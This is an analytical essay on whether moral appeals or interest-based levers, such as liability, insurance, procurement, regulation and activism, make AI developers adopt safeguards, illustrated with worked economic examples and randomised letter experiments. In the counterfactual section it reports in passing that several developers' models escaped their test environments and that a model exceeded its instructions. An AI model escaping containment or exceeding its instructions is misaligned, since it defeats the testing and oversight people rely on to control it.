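# Moral appeals versus interest-based arguments in changing AI developer safety behaviour

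## The question and the terms it needs

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Within legal limits that are still new and fairly loose, they decide how long to test a model, how well to guard it against theft and misuse, and when to release it. Employees, campaigners, customers, investors and governments have tried to make these companies more careful. Some argue that being careful is morally right, while others argue that it is in a company's interest, or make it so by suing, refusing to buy or insure, or passing laws. Polluters, drug makers and software firms faced the same mixture of pressures earlier, and what changed their behaviour is part of the evidence on what might change an AI company's.

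Suppose a developer has finished a model but not one of its safeguards, a misuse classifier. This is a separate AI program that checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks exchanges that would help with, say, a cyberattack. Finishing the classifier would take six more weeks, and four parties want the developer to wait. An engineer tells the chief executive that strangers will get hurt if the company releases the model now, and that it has no right to put them at risk. A bank, one of the larger customers, will not sign next year's contract until the classifier works. The company's lawyer warns that a hacked hospital could sue. The insurer intends to stop covering such claims.

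Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made roughly this choice in November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company had held back the general release of new models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to release, while Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describe them as a delay to training. The company may well have delayed both. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

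### Arguments and levers

The engineer is making a *moral appeal*, an argument that a firm should act because it is right, or because other people would suffer otherwise, whatever the consequences for the firm. The lawyer is making an *interest-based argument*, which holds that acting safely serves the firm's own profit, legal safety, reputation or survival. The lawyer's argument is about avoiding a loss. An interest-based argument about making a gain is a *business case*, such as a sales director's argument that banks would pay extra for a well-guarded model. A moral appeal still applies if the consequences for the firm change, but an interest-based argument may not. If courts stopped hearing such suits, for example, the lawyer's argument would no longer apply, while the engineer could still make the same one.

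A *lever* is something that changes a firm's actual costs and benefits. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, is a lever. So are insurance terms, safety laws, and procurement, meaning purchases by governments or large customers who can write safety requirements into the contract. The lawyer's memo about lawsuits is not a lever because it only describes the incentive that lawsuits create.

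A memo about a risk can change a decision only if its reader had missed or underrated the risk. A chief executive who has already counted the legal costs learns nothing from it. A lawsuit can work without persuading the defendant, but it has to be large enough to matter. Safety advocates should therefore put their effort into writing better memos if memos change what AI companies do, and into talking to legislators and plaintiffs' lawyers if it takes lawsuits.

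The bank and the insurer are hard to classify. When the bank refuses to sign, it pulls a lever, because the firm loses the contract. A consultant who only predicted that banks would refuse would be making an interest-based argument about a lever that someone else controls. *Regulatory threat*, the prospect of a law, is even harder to classify. Nothing has changed in the firm's accounts yet, but the firm may act early to prevent or shape the law, in which case the threat has already had much of the law's effect.

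Moral pressure can also become material pressure on a firm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits join Anthropic because they admire some responsible practice of the company's. He asks them to tell the employers they turned down, and says those employers almost always become more interested in the practice. The recruits' motive may be entirely moral, but the rival faces a shortage of engineers, which harms its interests. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's good influence, and he names neither a rival nor a practice, so his account makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is.

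Conversely, a firm may give a moral reason for a profitable act. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay. Karpf (2026) had already pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down while his company was winning the race. Neither fact proves the moral reason false. The rise in the share price cannot have caused the announcement that preceded it, although the hope of a rise could have.

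Some speakers present moral reasons in commercial terms. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) starts from earlier findings that employees think economic language is the best way to persuade managers on social issues. Companies also adapt their reasons to their audience. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing that US law required before its share sale. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was downplaying its willingness to bear real costs for safety. The same danger supports a moral appeal if the concern is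 the people who might die, and an interest-based argument if the concern is the stock. A company's stated reason is therefore rather poor evidence of its actual one.

### Who inside a firm can be moved

"The company" is also several groups of people with different powers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusually elaborate division of those powers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance shareholders' money against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The seven founders together control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Employees' special shares carry votes only on certain questions,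 and outside investors get one vote per ordinary share, which leaves them in a permanent minority. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

The same argument may work quite differently on each of these groups. Founders who cannot lose a shareholder vote are free to act on a moral appeal that costs money, or to ignore it. The law lets directors give weight to the public's interest without specifying how much. Staff mostly cannot vote a delay through, but they can refuse work, resign or talk to reporters, so a moral appeal that persuades enough of them gives the founders a self-interested reason to respond. Investors can sell their shares, and interest-based arguments would probably suit them best. It is therefore a little surprising that they bid up Anthropic's shares on news of a delay. They may have taken the delay as a sign of prudence, or bought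 for other reasons.

Managers below the top also matter because they allocate time and budgets. Mayer and colleagues found moral language more influential with managers than economic language. According to the University of Michigan's *Fostering social change at work takes more than money*, moral language can be more effective when the employee frames the issue to fit the company's values and mission. If that carries over to AI, a moral appeal should be more effective at a company whose charter names humanity as the beneficiary than at one without such a statement.

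### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning, and a *large* frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

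The leading developers publish a *frontier safety framework*, a policy on how they will test for severe risks and which safeguards they will add. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Most center on a conditional plan. The developer names a capability threshold, the level at which a model could enable severe harm, such as by helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It then tests the model, trying to draw out its full capabilities so that the results do not understate the danger. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds barriers to misuse and tightens security around the weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the model. If those safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back.

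METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found misuse barriers in all twelve frameworks and model weight security in eleven. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. On the whole, fewer companies had made commitments that could stop a launch.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company applied its framework to its Astra model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This crossed the framework's "Critical" threshold, which required stronger safeguards.

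Companies revise these documents often, so METR's counts reflect only the versions in place at the end of 2025. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the July version centres on industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

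The bigger change is legal. After the White House collected voluntary promises from seven AI companies in 2023, Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, questioned how much force such promises would have without legislation. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which the statute defines by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, including when a developer breaks its own framework, which previously risked embarrassment. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices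 line up with the Californian and European rules.

### Promises, compliance and practice

A *safety commitment* is a public statement by a developer of what it will or will not do for safety. Persuading a developer to make one achieves something, but perhaps not much. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had signed up to the commitments of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had not published a framework. AI Lab Watch, a project that scores AI companies on safety, urges them to demonstrate that they are doing what they announced and to distinguish plans from binding commitments. It also recommends conditional commitments, in which a company promises to act if it gets assurance that all the other leading developers will. These are attractive when acting alone would harm the company and achieve nothing, but if the assurance never comes, the company can keep its promise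 without ever doing anything.

It is hard to judge whether a company keeps its word, because companies rewrite their own promises. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days later than its three-month rule allowed. It then lengthened the interval to six months because, it said, rushed tests are worse. That may be a good reason, but after enough such changes a company can keep all its current promises while having promised much less than it originally did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, stresses that the company had always been able to revise the policy, including its key commitments. A fair assessment would therefore compare a company's conduct with the wording in force when the promise fell due, and count any weakening of that wording separately.

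People outside the company mostly care about its practice, meaning the tests it runs, the safeguards it switches on and the models it holds back. A company can change its practice without promising anything, for example by delaying a launch when no rule required it to. It can also keep a promise without making anyone safer, if it promised only what it was already doing. Some research measures an effect that comes before any promise or change in practice. Mayer and colleagues counted it as success when an employee got a manager to spend time on an issue, which is much less than a change to the company's product.

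### The counterfactual test

To credit an argument with changing a company's behaviour, one has to ask what the company would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, so the evidence is always indirect.

Anthropic's delay shows how easily a decision can be credited to the wrong cause. On the day its shares began trading, as Nolan reported, more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. The Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, whose party had just won a majority, had promised to make AI regulation a top priority. Any of these could look like the cause, but Amodei had argued for a slower pace two months before in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he also hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. In the same month, OpenAI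 paused the training of its most advanced models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

So a rival made a similar choice well before the November protest. That suggests both companies were responding to the same cause, most likely the incidents over the summer in which several developers' models escaped their test environments. The protesters may still have made Anthropic's delay longer or made it happen sooner. It is also unclear whether a moral or an interest-based argument worked at OpenAI, because a model that exceeds its instructions both endangers strangers and makes a bad product.

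The test misleads when more than one argument would have been enough. If the engineer and the lawyer could each have won the six weeks alone, removing either argument changes nothing, and a careless analyst would conclude that neither mattered. The analyst also has to ask what would have happened without both. Some successes are also invisible, because nothing changes when staff talk a company out of dropping a safeguard.

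Theory can show when safety should be in a firm's interest. Randomised experiments can show whether a message changed someone's choice, and statistical studies can show whether firms that faced a lever or were bound by a pledge behaved differently from other firms. Tracing the history of a change can show which pressure came first and who acted on it. The public record of AI companies can show what they promised and what they then did, while testimony can show what the people involved believe moved them.

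## What theory predicts about when a firm pays for safety

Economists usually start from a firm that compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on other people, so the result depends on how much of it the firm would have to pay for and how much the firm cares about the rest. The firm buys the safeguard if

*sB* + *a*(1 − *s*)*B* ≥ *C*

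Here *B* is the expected harm the safeguard prevents, *s* is the share of that harm the firm would bear itself, and *C* is the safeguard's cost. The moral weight *a* is the dollar value the firm places on sparing someone else a dollar of loss. It is 0 for a firm that cares only about its own money and 1 for a firm that treats a stranger's loss as its own. A moral appeal is meant to raise *a*. A lever changes *s* or *C*, and an interest-based argument is meant to correct managers' beliefs about *s* or *C*.

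Suppose a developer can spend $50m on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $10bn accident this year from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is 1% of $10bn, or $100m, so the safeguard is worth its price to society as a whole. But if the firm would bear only 30% of the harm, the safeguard saves it $30m and saves others $70m. If the firm values a dollar of other people's losses at *a* times a dollar of its own, it buys the safeguard when 30 + 70*a* ≥ 50, which requires *a* to be at least about 0.29.

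If the safeguard also delays the release and the firm loses $60m to a rival as a result, the total cost is $110m and *a* has to exceed 1.14. Even a firm that counts other people's losses as its own would decline the safeguard. A selfish firm that is liable for all of the harm would also decline, because the safeguard would save it only $100m. Most of the $60m isn't a loss to society, since the rival gains what the firm loses. A rule that makes both companies wait can succeed where moral concern and liability both fail, because neither company can release first, so the $60m loss disappears and the threshold drops back to 0.29.

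If the firm has no rival, liability alone can also be enough to make it buy the safeguard. If the courts made the firm bear 60% of the harm, the safeguard would save it $60m, so the firm would buy it even with *a* = 0.

These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. A manager who thinks the safeguard cuts the risk only from 2% to 1.9% expects it to prevent $10m of harm, and would need a moral weight of about 6.7 to buy it. Some disputes that seem to be about a company's ethics may be about the size of *B*.

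### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm with $3bn can pay only $3bn of a $10bn court award. Such a firm is *judgment-proof*, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so the prospect of damages deters it too little. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. For the same reason, the developer above might bear only 30% of the harm, even if the law made it liable for all of it.

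In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses a level of care *x*, and more care lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The socially best level minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer who is indifferent to risk and has assets *y*, smaller than *h*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, so he spends too little on care. He may also take up activities he shouldn't engage in at all. For example, a utility with $100m in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose only $100m.

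The legal rule makes a large difference. Under strict liability, an injurer pays whenever it causes an accident. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. For a developer with $3bn, the safeguard saves 1% of that, or $30m, under strict liability, which is too little to justify buying it. Under negligence, if a court would treat the safeguard as due care, buying it removes the liability altogether and saves 2% of $3bn, or $60m, so the developer buys it without any moral motive. Shavell proves the general version of this result, but it assumes that courts know what due care is, which is a demanding assumption for a technology this new.

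In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers whether leading AI companies would be judgment-proof (unable to pay damages) if they faced a $20bn liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, because each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. It is less clear whether smaller start-ups could, since much of their value lies in algorithms and in staff who can leave. So if a rich developer bears only 30% of a $10bn harm, the reason is probably something other than inability to pay. For example, victims may be unable to prove which company's model hurt them, especially when several AI systems were involved.

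When a firm fails, its owners also lose its future profits, so they may have more at stake than its current assets. Trout draws here on a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric, in which a firm can fail because of an accident or poor sales. A firm mainly worried about an accident may take even more care than society would want, while one mainly worried about poor sales takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict. A start-up that expects to disappear if a competitor beats it to market is mainly worried about sales, and the prospect of a ruinous lawsuit may hardly affect it.

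### Premiums and purchase orders

Under *regulation by insurance*, insurers make firms safer by pricing risk, setting conditions or refusing cover. Suppose the law required the developer to carry $6bn of insurance. A fair premium, one equal to the expected payout, would be $120m without the safeguard and $60m with it. The $60m discount would more than pay for the safeguard. The saving would show up in this year's accounts, so the firm would no longer be weighing a small chance of a distant lawsuit.

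A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy such a policy voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. This is the usual argument for compulsory insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines it with a similar example. A person who has $100,000 and might cause $1m of harm saves an expected $100 by cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If he has to carry $500,000 of cover, the same precaution lowers his premium by $500.

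That only works if the insurer can see the precaution. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and the firm takes less care because the insurer will pay for the harm. An insurer could check fairly easily that a developer runs a misuse classifier, but it would be harder to check how carefully staff investigate what the classifier flags. When insurers can't see precautions, Shavell finds that compulsory insurance may be worse than just requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets.

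A fair premium also can't stop a race. Even if the insurance covers the full $10bn, the safeguard earns a discount of only $100m, which is less than the $110m it costs the firm when there is a rival. Trout agrees that pricing alone leaves the firm with the same trade-off. He puts his hopes in other things insurers do, such as paying for safety research, enforcing safety codes and refusing cover. An insurer that covers several developers doesn't care which of them wins, so it could hold them all to the same minimum safety standard. Trout thinks this would take a legal mandate and a specialised insurer, preferably one that the developers own jointly. He works for an AI insurance company, which may make him more hopeful than others, but he concedes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or helped clients avoid liability through box-ticking.

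A large buyer can change the decision without any accident or court case. If the bank in the earlier example refuses to sign until the classifier works, and its contract is worth $20m in profit, the developer's own saving rises from $30m to $50m, just enough to justify paying for the classifier. If waiting would also lose the developer $60m to a rival, the contract would have to be worth $80m. But if the bank makes the same demand of the rival, the rival may gain much less by releasing early. The developer's assets don't matter, since even a poor firm can lose a sale. However, the bank wants to protect itself, so it has little reason to demand safeguards against harm to people who are not its customers, and the market protects those people least.

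### Competition in the AI supply chain

So far competition has made firms less careful, but Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that it can also make them more careful. His model has one company that provides a language model and at least two competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. It then bargains with each firm over an access fee, each firm decides how much safety training to add, and the firms choose how much to produce. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation. The provider bears none of these costs directly, and gains from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

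The cost of accidents in the model falls as *b*/*N*^β, where *N* is the effective amount of safety training data, *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β measures how quickly training helps. Each batch of data therefore saves less than the one before.

Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, but the industry gains nothing from that shift. By Tsoy's formulas, if five firms sell fairly similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), a small cut in one firm's costs adds about 2.3 times as much to its own profit as to the industry's. More competition doesn't always make products safer, though, because each additional competitor also reduces every firm's sales, and with them the amount that a firm wants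 to spend on its own safety training.

The provider, by contrast, may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every firm but bargaining gives it only part of the value. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each negotiates alone.

Tsoy then compares three remedies. Audits that enforce a minimum safety level never lower safety spending in the model, but they reduce profits, and an overly strict standard could drive the provider out of the market or persuade firms not to use AI. Larger fines for accidents also raise spending and reduce profits. Subsidies raise both spending and profits, at the taxpayer's expense, but they have to go to the right company. Subsidizing the firms raises total spending if they already pay for some safety training, but if they leave it all to the provider, the subsidy should go to the provider. Tsoy assumes that regulators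 enforce the rules perfectly, which makes audits look more effective than they would be in practice.

In an extension of the model, if a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody's safety spending changes. Only additional liability can change that spending, and its effects are mixed because lower profits leave less reason to invest.

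The main model assumes that the competing firms are identical and that access to AI does not let any of them drive the others out. Tsoy allows for unequal costs in an appendix, and the provider behaves in much the same way. He also sets catastrophic risks aside. The model therefore has no equivalent of the $60m that a developer loses by letting a rival release first, and it includes no moral motives. It is probably a decent guide to why a travel agency would pay for a chatbot that gives better advice, but it can't be used to predict whether a developer would hold back a model that might help someone attack a hospital.

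### Acting before the law does

When a firm faces the threat of regulation, it also weighs the expected cost of a law that the safeguard might help it avoid. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that because political campaigns are expensive, a firm can prevent one by improving just enough that the campaign is no longer worth its cost.

Suppose a strict law would be worth $100m to the public but would take $60m of campaigning to win. The public would campaign and come out $40m ahead. If the industry first voluntarily adopts safeguards worth $50m to the public, the law would add only another $50m, less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public is then $50m ahead instead of $40m, and the industry has avoided the stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues establish conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off in this way,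 once political costs are counted. They also report that firms cut toxic releases more where membership of conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation, had grown.

It follows that a firm should do the least that will prevent regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tests whether voluntary action has this effect, using experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much tougher environmental rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. That gives companies a reason to make promises together. It also suggests that a campaigner who wins a weak promise from the whole industry may have made a strong law less likely.

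### Pressure without the state

Activists can also impose costs on firms directly, without going through government. Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, calls this *private politics*. In 2000 Greenpeace attacked Coca-Cola, a sponsor of the Sydney Olympics, for using refrigerants that warm the climate. It offered the public a poster, to be pasted on vending machines, that showed Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap. Coca-Cola announced, without any change in the law, that it would stop using the gases by the 2004 Games.

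A campaign that would cost the developer $20m in lost sales has the same effect as the bank's contract, but it depends on the public. Baron (2001) argues in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* that an activist has influence because the public might support the cause. Activists therefore need a moral argument that persuades ordinary people to stop buying from the company, even if it never persuades the company's managers.

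Baron expects companies to be most vulnerable to boycotts if they sell to consumers who can easily switch. This fits chatbot subscriptions fairly well, but large business contracts less so. He suspects that most boycotts fail and that people remember the ones that worked. But counting boycotts would understate their influence, because many firms change their practices to avoid becoming a target, much as a legislature rewrites bills it expects a president to veto.

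A good reputation may not protect a company. BP presented itself as the environmentally responsible oil company before it had met that standard, and Greenpeace used that image to press it over drilling in the Arctic. But Anheuser-Busch resisted a boycott threat from Jesse Jackson in the early 1980s, largely because it could point to its record of employing and buying from minorities. AI companies that advertise their caution are probably closer to BP's position.

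Activists also choose their targets, which makes their success rates hard to compare. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) models some activists who threaten firms and others who offer them expertise and a good reputation. When campaigns take place in the model, the threatening activists face firms that care only about profit, and the cooperative activists work with responsible firms. Comparing the two groups' success rates would therefore mostly compare two kinds of firm. The two kinds of activist also help each other. The more harmful the threatened campaign, the harder firms compete to work with the cooperative activist, who therefore has a reason to help fund the campaign.

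### When an incentive weakens a moral motive

Everything so far assumes that motives add up, so that a fine or a profit argument doesn't weaken the moral motive. *Crowding out* happens when a payment, penalty or profit argument does weaken it. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), explain this with a model of people who do good for three reasons: they care about the cause, they want the reward, and they want others (or themselves) to think well of them. Observers see the good deed and have to guess the motive. A person who gives blood for free looks generous, but one who is paid $50 may have done it for the money. The payment adds a financial reason to give but weakens the reputational one, so total donations can fall.

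Penalties can also backfire. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study in which parents picked up their children late from day care more often after the centres began fining parents for lateness. They also warn against assuming that incentives always backfire, since there is plenty of evidence that pay works in ordinary jobs.

A developer with a moral weight of 0.5 that would bear 30% of the harm values the safeguard at 30 + 35 = $65m and buys it. Suppose a new law raises its share to 40%, but managers start to treat safety as a matter for the legal department and the moral weight falls to 0.1. The firm now values the safeguard at 40 + 6 = $46m and declines it, so the law has backfired. If the law had raised the share to 60%, the firm would have bought the safeguard even with a moral weight of zero. Crowding out is therefore mainly an objection to weak incentives.

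Bénabou and Tirole model individuals, so their results may not apply to companies. A company has no self-image in the ordinary sense, but its founders and researchers do, and outsiders guess at a company's motives much as they guess at a person's. In the model, publicity strengthens the wish to look good but also makes good deeds look like advertising.

### Staff whose convictions cost money

Employees' moral convictions can also lead a selfish firm to pay for safety, because replacing staff who resign is expensive. Suppose 40 researchers would resign if the developer released its model without the safeguard, and each would cost $2m to replace. The safeguard would then save the firm $80m in replacement costs and $30m in expected harm to itself, which together equal the $110m that the safeguard costs when a rival is in the race. A firm with no moral motive would now wait.

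The threat has to be credible, and the staff have to be hard to replace and able to see what the company is doing. Trout points out that California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, so AI researchers there can easily move to a competitor. He also recalls that OpenAI's employees threatened to leave en masse when its board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, though they were defending an executive rather than a safeguard. Staff who are hard to replace can push for whatever they want, including a faster release if they hold shares and want the price to rise. A company may also learn to hire people who don't object to what it is doing.

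The economists de Bettignies and Robinson suggest that a firm can profit from behaving responsibly when regulation is poor. Responsible employees value the chance to correct social ills at work, and the firm can keep part of that value for itself, presumably by paying them less. In some settings, it does best to lobby for worse rules so that its good behaviour stays valuable. On this theory, a company with sincere staff and excellent voluntary safeguards could oppose safety law.

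### Where the predictions conflict

Tsoy's model and the $60m example lead to different conclusions about whether competition makes firms safer, but both could be right about different harms. Competition should improve safety when accidents harm customers who can switch to another firm and making the product safer doesn't delay its release. It should reduce safety when accidents harm strangers and the safeguard takes time. One would then expect AI companies to compete hard on reliability while putting off expensive precautions against catastrophe.

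The effect of adding a profit argument to a moral one is also in dispute. If motives add up, the combination should persuade at least as many managers as either argument alone. But the profit argument may crowd out moral motivation, in which case the combination could persuade fewer, especially if the promised gain is small. Experiments can test this directly, at least on individuals.

A firm that adopted a safeguard to avoid a law or a boycott can be expected to let it lapse once the threat has passed. If the firm acted because its founders cared about safety, or because its researchers would otherwise leave, a friendlier government would probably make little difference. Both kinds of firm behave the same way while the threat lasts, so the informative cases are those where the pressure behind a promise has ended.

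The theories also make different predictions about a company that grows rich. In Shavell's model, wealth makes a firm more careful because it has more to lose in court. Evans and Gilpatric's model suggests that the effect of wealth depends on what the firm fears most, and a company worth hundreds of billions may still believe that one late release would put it out of business.

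## Randomised experiments on moral and self-interested messages

In January 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to 20,000 building contractors in California who were probably breaking a federal rule on lead paint. Dust from old lead paint can harm children's learning and development, so contractors who renovate homes, childcare centres or preschools built before 1978 need a lead-safe certificate. To get one, a contractor fills in an online form and attests that trained workers will handle any job involving lead paint. Only about 3% of the Californian contractors licensed for this kind of work had a current certificate, and the agency had no budget for more inspections.

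Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Sending a Message*, worked with the agency to test which argument would persuade the rest. They took 25,000 contractors without a current certificate and split them at random into five groups of 5,000. One group received nothing. Everyone else received the same plain letter, which covered the rule, the steps for complying and the possible penalties. For three of the groups, the agency added a paragraph:

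- a warning that the EPA prioritises inspections of firms without certificates, and that many inspected firms end up paying penalties
- a moral appeal, with a description of what lead does to babies, children and adults, and a reminder that the health of customers, employees and the community depended on the recipient
- a business case, namely that Home Depot, a large chain of hardware stores, had begun hiring only certified contractors for work on older homes

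Each contractor's letter was chosen at random, so the groups should have been alike in every other way. Four months later, 736 of the contractors had obtained a certificate. Contractors who had never held one before responded differently from those who had let an old one lapse.

| Letter | All contractors | Never certified | Certificate lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Plain | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
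| Plain, with inspection warning | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Plain, with moral appeal | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Plain, with business case | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

The plain letter had by far the largest effect, raising the number of new certificates from 11 to 200. Presumably many contractors had not known about the rule or had forgotten to renew. Two of the three extra paragraphs seem to have lowered the response.

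The inspection warning helped only with contractors who had never held a certificate, raising the rate from 2.2% to 3.3% (p < 0.01). If the two letters worked equally well, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Among lapsed contractors, the warning made no detectable difference (p = 0.75). Across both groups, it produced 38 more certificates than the plain letter, but with a p-value of about 0.06, this difference just missed the usual 0.05 standard. The result for new contractors is therefore firmer than the overall ranking.

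The moral appeal did about as well as the plain letter among new contractors (p = 0.35) and worse among lapsed ones (p = 0.04). The business case did worse than the plain letter in both groups (p = 0.02 and p < 0.01). In the published counts, the moral appeal produced 163 certificates and the business case 124 (p ≈ 0.02 for the difference).

The best and worst paragraphs both appealed to self-interest, and the moral one came in between. Appealing to fear of a loss worked better than appealing to hope of a gain, at least for the gain tested.

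Somewhat oddly, a true statement about Home Depot put contractors off. Short and colleagues suggest that they may have taken the letter for a sales pitch, or already known about Home Depot's policy and decided they could do without the work. Contractors who lived near a store responded no better than those who lived far away. The extra paragraph may also have drawn attention away from the penalties.

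Lapsed contractors may have resented the moral appeal for suggesting that they were endangering their neighbours. They had trained for this work once and may have thought that a new certificate would make nobody safer. Short and colleagues point out that almost everyone thinks exposing children to lead is wrong, but that a missing certificate doesn't obviously seem immoral. They advise regulators to be careful with moral appeals when a rule is procedural.

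The trial did not include a purely moral letter, because even the plain version mentioned penalties. It measured the effect of a regulator adding a moral appeal to a legal demand. A letter about children's health alone might have done better or worse.

The inspection warning was an interest-based argument, unaccompanied by any change in enforcement. The EPA carried out about 1,100 lead-paint inspections a year nationwide, reaching less than 0.5% of renovators. The warning was accurate but did not state the odds of inspection. Short and colleagues think that new contractors may have been startled to learn that the agency knew about them, while lapsed ones may have already known how rare inspections were. If so, the effect could wear off as more contractors learn how unlikely an inspection is.

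Home Depot, by contrast, adopted its hiring policy under legal pressure, in a settlement with the EPA that included a $20.75m penalty. The settlement changed how a very large buyer chose its contractors, yet contractors who heard about the change were less likely to get certified than those who didn't.

Even with the warning, 95% of recipients did not get certified, though some may not do work the rule covers. Short and colleagues counted certificates rather than measuring dust, so their results don't show whether the newly certified firms spread less of it.

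### Tax letters in Israel and Bulgaria

Tax authorities have tried similar letters for decades. Short and colleagues cite some trials in which moral letters raised tax payments, others in which they lowered them, and others in which they had no effect. Most research on tax evasion concerns individuals, but two trials compared how moral and deterrent messages affected companies.

The earlier experiment, reported in Ariel's *Deterrence and moral persuasion effects on corporate tax compliance* (2012), covered 4,395 corporations in Israel. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates programmes against crime, 731 companies received a letter that threatened punishments from fines to criminal prosecution and announced new auditing methods. Another 732 received a letter that left out punishment and stressed that taxes pay for public services. The remaining 2,932 got no letter.

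Ariel compared the sales companies reported, the tax they paid and the deductions they claimed in the first four months of 2007 with the same months of 2006. Neither letter produced a statistically significant improvement overall. Companies that received the moral letter claimed more deductions afterwards, which reduced state revenue, though the larger deductions weren't necessarily dishonest.

Both kinds of message worked in Bulgaria, where many employers report only part of an employee's wage and pay the rest in cash, which saves both sides payroll tax. In the experiment reported in *How to Improve Small Firms’ Payroll Tax Compliance?* (Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz, 2024), the tax authority sent electronic messages to 68,580 small and medium-sized firms in July 2017. A neutral message with a link to a helpful website went to 10,000 firms. Another 40,000 received the same text plus a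 reminder that paying tax is a civic duty and pays for public services. The reminder came in four versions. The shortest had no further content, while the longest added examples, a line about how much the state needed the firm's money, and a photograph of a playground.

The other 18,580 firms learned that they might face an audit. Most received a specific probability of 1%, 10%, 40% or 60%, and the tax authority then audited firms at the announced rate. Real enforcement therefore backed the Bulgarian messages, unlike the EPA's warning.

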